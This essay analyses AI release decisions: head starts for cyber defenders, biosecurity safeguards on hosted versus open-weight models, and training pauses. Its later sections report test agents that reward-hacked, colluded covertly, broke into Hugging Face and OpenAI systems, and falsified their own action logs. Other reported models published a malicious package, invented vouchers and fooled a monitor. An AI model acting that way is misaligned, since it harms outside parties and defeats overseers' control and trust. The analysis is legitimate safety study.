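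Three quantities determine how much a head start is worth. They are the time $D$ until attackers have a comparable tool, the average time $\tau$ that defenders take to complete a repair, and the share $u$ of systems that nobody ever repairs. The last group includes old devices without support, abandoned programs and computers whose owners ignore updates. If defenders repair the rest at a steady rate, the share of flaws still open when attackers catch up is

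$$u+(1-u)e^{-D/\tau}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 serious flaws. The inputs below are invented.

| Head start | Average repair time | Never repaired | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 20% | 308 |
| 12 months | 3 months | 20% | 215 |
| 6 months | 1.5 months | 20% | 215 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 5% | 179 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 20% | 685 |

Repairing flaws twice as fast helps exactly as much as doubling the head start. Reaching most of the systems that nobody would otherwise repair helps even more, because no delay can bring the total below 200 while a fifth of the flaws are never repaired. If repairs take a year on average, a six-month delay leaves more than two thirds of the flaws open.

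The formula is too optimistic for defenders because attackers can study a published repair, called a patch, to learn where the flaw was and then attack anyone who has not installed it. Anthropic tested this with Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, it built 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. A patch can therefore increase the risk to people who are slow to install it, and $\tau$ has to include the time they take to do so.

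### How long the head start lasts

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Some might release them without safeguards. An open-weight release would end the head start altogether, since nobody can recall published weights.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On October 16, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at 6 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. If a lag of 6 to 7 months also holds for Mythos Preview, its open-weight equivalent was due between early October and early November.

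The gap looks shorter for AI capabilities in general. In late May, Epoch AI estimated that it had averaged four months since January. The cyber estimates are the better guide here, but even they probably overstate the head start, because an attacker might steal a closed model or bypass the safeguards on one that is for sale.

Uren (2026), a cybersecurity columnist, was premature in arguing in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Even a gap of a few months is useful to anyone who can repair software in weeks, because they can fix flaws before open-weight models catch up.

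One company's restrictions can also last longer if its rivals restrict their models too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai was at first giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. The model's weights were public by mid-October. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at building exploits.

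### How much defenders repaired

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is the best example of a developer using its head start. It fixed 423 security flaws in the browser in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits both more capable models and its own better methods of directing them.

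Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and publishes a running count of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May 22, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November 2.

| Flaws in open-source projects | May 22 | November 2 |
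|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Many of the reports were recent in November, so the 12 percent makes patching look slower than it was. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, about 60 percent of the flaws reported by then would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Open-source software therefore looks much more like the last row of the invented example than the first.

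The backlog may overstate the number of real, unfixed flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without independent review, so some will be false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Almost five months into the programme, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic claimed 421 fixed flaws on its dashboard but listed only 202 in its public ledger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Garrity works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but his objections are specific and anyone can check them.

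The main shortage was people to fix the flaws. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. The company put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. Presumably the average covers only flaws that had been fixed. Companies working on their own code did far better. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model.

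With hindsight, the balance between $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations looks wrong. The credits pay for some repair work, since many partners use the model to write patches, but unpaid maintainers with a queue of bug reports need time and money more than they need further scans.

### When similar models became widely available

By October 2026, people outside the programme could find serious security flaws with ordinary paid access to a model. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. An attacker could use it to take control of the computer behind a site. Several parties found the flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol and planned to distribute a fix before announcing it, but the news leaked more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, who released fixed versions ahead of schedule, wrote that his team had heard only that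 something was coming in PHP and had found the flaw on its own that night.

Later that month Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Mozilla publishes its code changes before it ships a new version. For each of six releases, the model used those changes to build an exploit that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per exploit. Even someone who installed every update on the first day would have been exposed until the update shipped.

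Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August. Nothing in the public record by early December amounts to a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence of how much Glasswing helped, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

Hurried repairs carry their own risk. Between November 12 and 17, Microsoft's email, American air traffic, several large banks and the National Security Agency's classified internal network all suffered outages. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, reported that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied the country was under systemic attack. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that every affected organisation ruled out hacking and most blamed an upgrade or fix that went wrong. According to a *Washington Sun* report relayed by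 McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, bank executives and the agency told Congress that the outages came from attempts to close gaps that AI models had identified. That explanation rests on three anonymous sources. If it is right, a longer head start would also have given organisations time to test their repairs properly.

### Defenders who were left out

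Restricted release can put a hospital that is not on Anthropic's list at greater risk. As organisations with access become harder to attack, criminals may turn to the hospital instead. Attackers can also use the patches that partners publish to learn about flaws in software the hospital has not yet updated. Anthropic acknowledged the general problem in June, when it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best tools. About 200 organisations had access at the time.

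But most partners make software that others use. When Microsoft repairs Windows, the hospital is safer too if it installs the update. A general release in April would also have been worse for the hospital than no access, because over 99 percent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. A defender has to close every flaw, since an attacker needs only one. On the day Anthropic announced the restriction, the independent software developer Simon Willison judged it necessary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). That seems right on balance, but the case for the restriction weakens with each month that repairs don't reach the people left out.

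The complaint that a private company decided whom to protect is harder to answer. Anthropic published its criteria but, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June, so outsiders could not check how it had applied the criteria. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the *Financial Times*, noted that the countries involved were friendly to the United States. Software in other countries also has flaws, and exclusive access gives its holders power over those who lack it.

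On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval, and Fable 5 also returned. A government has a better claim than a company to decide who gets access to such models. But this order restricted access by nationality, which has little to do with whose software most needs repair, and for a time it also left American defenders without the models.

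## Biological misuse: safeguards on hosted models and the release of weights

Software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks of learning about it, but protecting people against a new virus takes far longer, and the virus spreads by itself in the meantime. Two developers handled this danger very differently. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 through a service it controlled, with new safeguards meant to keep it from helping with biological weapons. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI published the weights of its model Beam.

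### Claude Opus 4: release with conditions

Anthropic's self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's protections to its abilities. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic may release a model that reaches this threshold only with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic said in a release announcement that these protections also apply if it hasn't yet established that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

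Anthropic could establish this for its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not for Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better on tests related to these weapons, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials with human participants, lists an improvement of 2.53 times with Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not come close to the threshold.

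Anthropic's safeguards aim to prevent sustained help with biological weapons. Specialists advised the company that making one involves many difficult steps over a long period, so an attacker would need to consult the model repeatedly. Anthropic therefore concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards on one question after another. Separate AI models, called classifiers, check each exchange as it happens and block a narrow range of harmful content, at first only about biological weapons. Slower systems review conversations afterward. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and aims to train its classifiers against each new one within days or weeks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some of the blocking.

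A thief who had the weights could run the model without the classifiers, so the stricter level also covers theft. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The weights are very large, so under this limit a thief would need a long time to copy them out and might trigger an alarm. Anthropic designed these controls mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers.

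Anthropic could release Opus 4 without delay because the safeguards were ready. It had started preparing them after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it expected that a later model might need them. Without them, its own policy would have ruled out a release until it could show that the model was below the threshold. Settling that could have taken a long time, since such tests become harder to interpret as models get closer to the threshold. Because the model was hosted, Anthropic could also tighten the classifiers if someone found a way around them, or remove them if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

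That was a sensible decision, though it depended heavily on Anthropic's own judgment that its safeguards were good enough. Testers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company says it fixed. The safeguards also don't stop Anthropic's leaders from misusing the model, and they do little about loss of control, although the limit on outgoing data might hinder a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere.

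### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

The risk of biological misuse depends largely on whether a model that answers questions well can also help a beginner do the lab work. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But a person can know the right answer and still fail to carry out the procedure in a lab.

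*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks modelled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus they worked with is not known to cause disease.

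The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. With AI, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The group with AI made somewhat more partial progress. In that group, 68.8 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of them also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to avoid contaminating them.

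The trial was also less informative than its size suggests. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which makes it better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

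AI helped much more with work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks related to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on some tasks they beat experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, compares the two trials and concludes that AI may help considerably more with digital analysis than with physical work.

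Both trials used models from about the middle of 2025, which were far behind the best models by December 2026. This gap weakens the reassuring result more than the worrying one, because newer models are unlikely to help less. Newer models can also do more of the work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that AI agents perform at the level of human experts on tasks that combine biology and software. In one demonstration, a model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot. A novice with such a robot would need less of the manual skill that participants lacked in 2025.

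However, the trial gave people a working laboratory and all the materials, and didn't ask them to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Someone working in secret would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and carry out the tasks as one project, which would be harder. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, presents the result as a snapshot of mid-2025 and a baseline for later studies. Repeating the trial with current models would be more useful than another set of written questions.

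### What the forecasters expected

A trial can measure success at a task, but the probability of an epidemic also depends on how many people would try to cause one and what would stop them. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about this, along with 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

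| Assumption | Risk in one year |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last row combines several measures. Developers would have to keep the strongest models' weights closed and make the models resistant to jailbreaks, and the law would require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures remove about 90 percent of the added risk. Releasing the weights of an equally capable model would break the requirement for closed weights.

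Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. A later survey makes it doubtful that the yearly risk is now 1.5 percent. After the summer of 2025, the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a similar question, which also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a median of 0.3 percent, even though AI had by then passed the virology test. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 0.005 to 1 percent.

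The same group had also forecast the result of the laboratory trial. Their median forecast was that 27 percent of people with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists forecast 40 percent, and the superforecasters came closest, at 16 percent. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, the median estimate of the risk of an outbreak fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They said it would rise to 0.7 percent if a future trial found that AI made success five times as likely. The forecasts are useful for comparing measures, but the percentages themselves are little more than informed guesses.

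### Weights that nobody can recall

Most of Anthropic's safeguards would stop working if it published a model's weights. The classifiers run on the company's computers, and someone who downloads a model doesn't have to install them. Nobody reviews the conversations or vets the users. The model may still refuse dangerous requests, but a user can train it further until it stops refusing. If the developer later discovers a serious problem, it can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

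Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model adds 0.01 percentage points a month to the risk of an epidemic, and that its developer notices after three months. If the model is hosted, the developer can fix the problem then, which limits the added risk to 0.03 points. If the weights are public, the developer cannot correct the mistake, and if the capability stays dangerous for five years, the added risk is 0.6 points, twenty times as much.

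Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes an unusually detailed biological assessment for an open-weight release. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61 percent, the highest of the 13 open-weight models compared. All 13 scored above 48 percent, and the reference score for human experts was 31 percent. On a broader virology test, Beam scored 52 percent and experts scored 21 percent.

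In another test, Beam refused only about 65 percent of the high-risk biological requests, even though no jailbreak was used. This was still the second-best result among the 13 models. Reflection AI had removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data from Beam's training material, but left filtering aimed at particular harms for future models. That seems like a missed opportunity, because it is probably harder to teach a model knowledge it never acquired than to remove its refusals.

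Reflection AI also ran a trial in which twenty people without scientific training each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but almost everyone scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85 percent of that group's points. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

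The trial can't support that conclusion. It had no group without AI, so it could not show whether either model was better than an ordinary internet search. A median score of zero also offers limited reassurance when only one capable user in a large population needs to succeed. The results suggest that Beam was no more helpful than Kimi K3, but this rests on the scores of three people.

### Small steps from one release to the next

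Reflection AI was mainly trying to judge Beam's marginal biological risk. It rated this risk "Limited", which under its rules means that the model does not materially change the threat compared with similar open-weight models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also uses similarly capable open models as its comparison.

For a single company this is a sound way to think, since Kimi K3 was already free to download. The trouble begins when every developer reasons in the same way, because each new model joins the group with which the next developer compares its own. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.3 percent, and each release raises it by a twentieth of its current level. No developer could detect so small a change with a trial of 20 people. After 33 releases the risk would be

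$$0.3\%\times 1.05^{33}\approx 1.5\%,$$

five times the original level, even though every developer had correctly reported that its own model made little difference.

Beam's results on the pathogen test show what such a step might look like. Beam scored 61 percent, negligibly higher than the previous best, GLM-5.2, at 60.7 percent. Another developer can now compare its next model with Beam. But comparing the 13 models with one another cannot show that the whole group has moved well past human experts.

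It would help if developers compared each model with what people could do at a fixed date, such as January 2025, as well as with its current rivals. They could also agree on an absolute limit, such as a maximum amount of help to novices in a laboratory trial. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of the release. The first developer to reach an absolute limit would have to stop or publish a weaker version, even if its model was only slightly better than the last one. This would be hard on that developer and would work only if its rivals accepted the same limit.

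### Why a short delay buys less than in cybersecurity

In the earlier software example, repairs took three months on average, so a six-month head start was enough to close 86 percent of the repairable flaws. If biological defences take five years on average, then by the same formula a six-month head start would be enough to complete only about 10 percent of them, even if people were already working on them.

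Screening of DNA orders, for example, has spread slowly. Specialists first recommended it in 2006. Eighteen years later, companies that screened voluntarily covered about 80 percent of the world's production, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), so a determined buyer could still order from a company that didn't screen. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites a 2026 open letter that still called for a legal requirement. Vaccines are also slow and expensive to develop. Grey and Segerie cite a 2023 estimate that developing a new virus might cost about $100,000, while a vaccine against it could cost more than $1 billion.

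The forecasts allow a rough comparison between delay and safeguards. If AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, the yearly risk would be 0.95 percentage points above normal. Delaying that capability by six months would avoid about half of one year's increase, and only once. Model safeguards together with mandatory screening would avoid 0.85 points every year. A developer that can safely host its model would therefore reduce the risk of biological misuse more by maintaining good safeguards than by pausing briefly.

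A short delay could still be worthwhile if it covered the last months before a particular defence was ready. If a law requiring all DNA suppliers to screen their orders were due to take effect in four months, it would make sense to postpone an open-weight release until then. If no such measure were under way, the world would be about as vulnerable after the delay as before it. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, identifies model safeguards and oversight of DNA production as two critical points for stopping an attack. Once a sufficiently capable model is freely available, stopping an attack depends much more on oversight of DNA production.

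Safeguards on hosted models also lose value as open-weight models catch up, which has taken several months in cybersecurity. In biology, 18 months passed between the releases of Opus 4 and Beam. Governments could have used that time to make screening compulsory, whether or not Anthropic had delayed Opus 4.

### The case for open release

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, argues for publishing model weights. By early August, 235 companies had signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Google, Meta and Reflection AI also signed. The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also argue that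 competition spreads the benefits of AI more widely. Broad access may check the power of the few companies that build the strongest models.

On safety, the signatories concede that the original developer cannot control published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they point out that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands without outsiders noticing. If many researchers can examine a model, more of them can find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The same applies in biology, where independent scientists could check what a model knows about pathogens and test ways to remove that knowledge without asking the developer's permission. Vaccine researchers could run a model on their own computers, where no classifier would wrongly flag their work as an attack.

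The letter's main argument about defence is weaker for biology. The signatories write that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, but their example is cybersecurity and they don't mention biology. An AI model can find a software flaw and help write the fix the same day, but a vaccine designed with AI still has to go through trials and manufacture. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". For an epidemic, that could mean waiting until many people had died, and by then the weights would already have spread widely.

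Some of the signatories have a commercial interest in open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that companies selling chips gain from every additional model. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has the opposite interest and did not sign. Its chief executive, Amodei, has argued that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable. Even so, in his response to the letter, reported by Fortune (2026), he opposed banning them, which he considers protectionist and ineffective, and preferred stronger safety testing of all models, open and closed. For biological risks, such testing would have to happen before the weights were public, and it would need a standard that did not rise with every release.

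## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: loss of control before public release

The release decisions at Anthropic and Reflection AI determined who outside each company could use its model. During an internal test at OpenAI in July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

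### The July attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent (a model that works through a task in many steps on its own) has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each on an isolated virtual computer, and intended them to work alone and without internet access. It left off the safeguards against cyberattacks that it uses for customers, to measure the agents' full ability.

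Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were probably impossible. On July 8 an agent that could not complete its task left a request for help in a shared internal system, and other agents soon found it and replied. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days. Two of these investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

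The agents were trying to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. Between July 13 and 19, agents attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

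None of this could have raised the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program checked only whether the text was correct. The agents could have passed by submitting what they already had.

The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried. At least 96 agents falsified small parts of the record of their own actions as an experiment. They were trying to fool the scoring program, and there was little sign that they wanted to deceive people.

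Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm about its internal network on July 19, and staff linked it to the break-in the next day. They then shut down the tests and removed the agents' access. Strictly speaking, this was only a partial loss of control, because people could still stop the agents once they noticed them. But by then the attack had lasted for days, and Hugging Face had already locked out the agents that were still running.

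Wijk and colleagues spent only six days investigating at OpenAI. OpenAI agreed on the questions with them in advance and could remove confidential details from their report. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of messages and agents are therefore more reliable than the account of motives.

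OpenAI attributes the incident partly to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In May and June, some agents earned rewards by cheating, and agents tried more often to probe the systems around them as training went on. OpenAI had also trained the model to be very persistent and to work with other agents through an approved tool. It believes this cooperation carried over to situations where it had not allowed agents to communicate. The impossible tasks also contributed. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93 percent were among the 198 that no model had solved.

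Redwood Research described the behaviour as seeking a high score rather than pursuing a long-term scheme (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). That is somewhat reassuring, because a model with a long-term scheme would have had good reason to behave well during the test and wait.

### Which delay would have helped

Holding back public release would not have prevented the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran the research model, which only a small number of OpenAI's staff used. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but these agents lacked the protections that customers get. When OpenAI later ran similar tests with the standard instructions and software from its coding product, the tendency to attack outside systems fell by more than 99 percent, so customers had a safer version than OpenAI's researchers did.

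Pausing training early enough might have helped. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. If OpenAI had stopped training then and repaired the tasks that rewarded cheating, the model might never have learned to cheat. By July it was too late, because the model was already being tested.

Stricter testing conditions would have been the most direct remedy, and OpenAI had two clear chances to impose them. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were passing messages and using a shared service to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that it could continue. On July 5, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI took the damaged system offline and halted its cyber tests. It fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. The repair also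 erased the agents' message board, but the leaders of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The agents had built a new board by the following day.

OpenAI paused for about two days and restarted once it had repaired the system, without understanding what the agents had been doing. A two-week pause would have been no better if nobody had investigated the agents' behavior. Removing the unsolved tasks would probably have helped a great deal, and so would monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its current system for reading agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors after studying this incident.

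Delaying internal use would have achieved little by itself, because the attack happened during the kind of test a company runs before deciding how widely to use a model. A rule like the one Gan analyses, which requires a company to do its capability research with an older model, would still have allowed the test. To prevent the attack, such a rule would have to treat testing as a form of use and require safeguards for it.

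### Two pauses in training

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack and to preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that Astra had no part in the attack. The pause was therefore partly a response to the danger of misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. OpenAI's own policy had committed it to pausing at the "Critical" threshold.

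OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found similar incidents. Claude models had attacked real systems during cyber tests that an outside partner had built and mistakenly left connected to the internet. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier promise to pause training, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how it now stopped some training.

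| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release; research runs that could execute code or reach the internet; all work with the model behind the attack | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models; cyber tests of those models, by outsiders and by its own staff |
| For how long | Two weeks for the training; the largest planned run was still on hold in late August | Several weeks for the training; only briefly for its own cyber tests |
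| Work done meanwhile | Stronger isolation, simulated attacks on its own defences, wider monitoring | A system that blocks escape attempts as they happen, stronger isolation, rules for outside testers |
| Conditions for restarting | Each type of work had to meet new security rules, with monitoring of all training and tests in which the strongest models use tools | The new blocking system had to be in place; some of the riskiest training waited for manual review or a better version of the system |

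These were the more useful kind of pause that Gan describes, in which a company spends the time on safety. OpenAI says monitoring now takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, so part of the slowdown will be permanent. Staff are expected to stop the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert about a possible serious breach is false.

The pauses were also short and partial. A British government spokesperson said in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that by around early September AISI had tested Astra ahead of its public release. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that what matters is having enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not the length of the delay. That seems right, but it makes the standard very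 important, and each company wrote its own and decided when it had met it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that slowing down should be predictable and verifiable instead of ad hoc. Amodei has also used these incidents to argue for pacing across the industry, and he signed an open letter on the subject.

A less publicised measure at Anthropic may be a better model. In April, months before any of these disclosures, the company froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, though training could continue. Staff flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for faults, including being broken or rewarding cheating, and put them back only after repair. The freeze targeted a likely cause of the behaviour, but it was imperfect because human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings that turned out to be correct.

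### Poor security or misaligned aims

These events could be read simply as security failures by the companies. OpenAI ran its most aggressive agents with reduced safeguards and misjudged a warning. Anthropic's partner left a connection open. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had been told they were in a simulation and kept writing that they believed it. It still holds that proper isolation would have prevented all of them.

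But Anthropic has since withdrawn the claim about what the models believed. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic replayed parts of this run with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

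AISI's tests are even harder to explain as a security lapse, because AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, all but two of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for the code. A human rejected it, and investigators found no real harm.

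An experiment also provides evidence that training produces this behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training did nothing comparable.

The two explanations are compatible. Weak security let the agents reach outside systems, and faulty training made them willing to attack those systems. But the two problems call for very different delays. A company can repair a sandbox in days or weeks and then test the repair by trying to break it, but it has no comparable test for a model's aims. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found none. In a simulated version of the incident, its newer models still took seriously harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with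 80 percent for Mythos 5. Even monitoring depends partly on the model's aims. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning convinced the monitor that everything was simulated.

### Two dangers inside the company

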